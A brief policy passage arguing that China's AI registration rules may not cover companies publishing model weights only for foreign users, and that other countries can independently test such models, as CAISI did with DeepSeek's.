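A developer's own government has the most direct power over it. But China's registration rules apply to services for the public inside China, so a company that only publishes weights for foreigners may fall outside them. An agreement with China would need to cover the publication of weights as well as chatbots. Until there is such an agreement, other countries can at least test these companies' models without permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, and warn companies that plan to use them.
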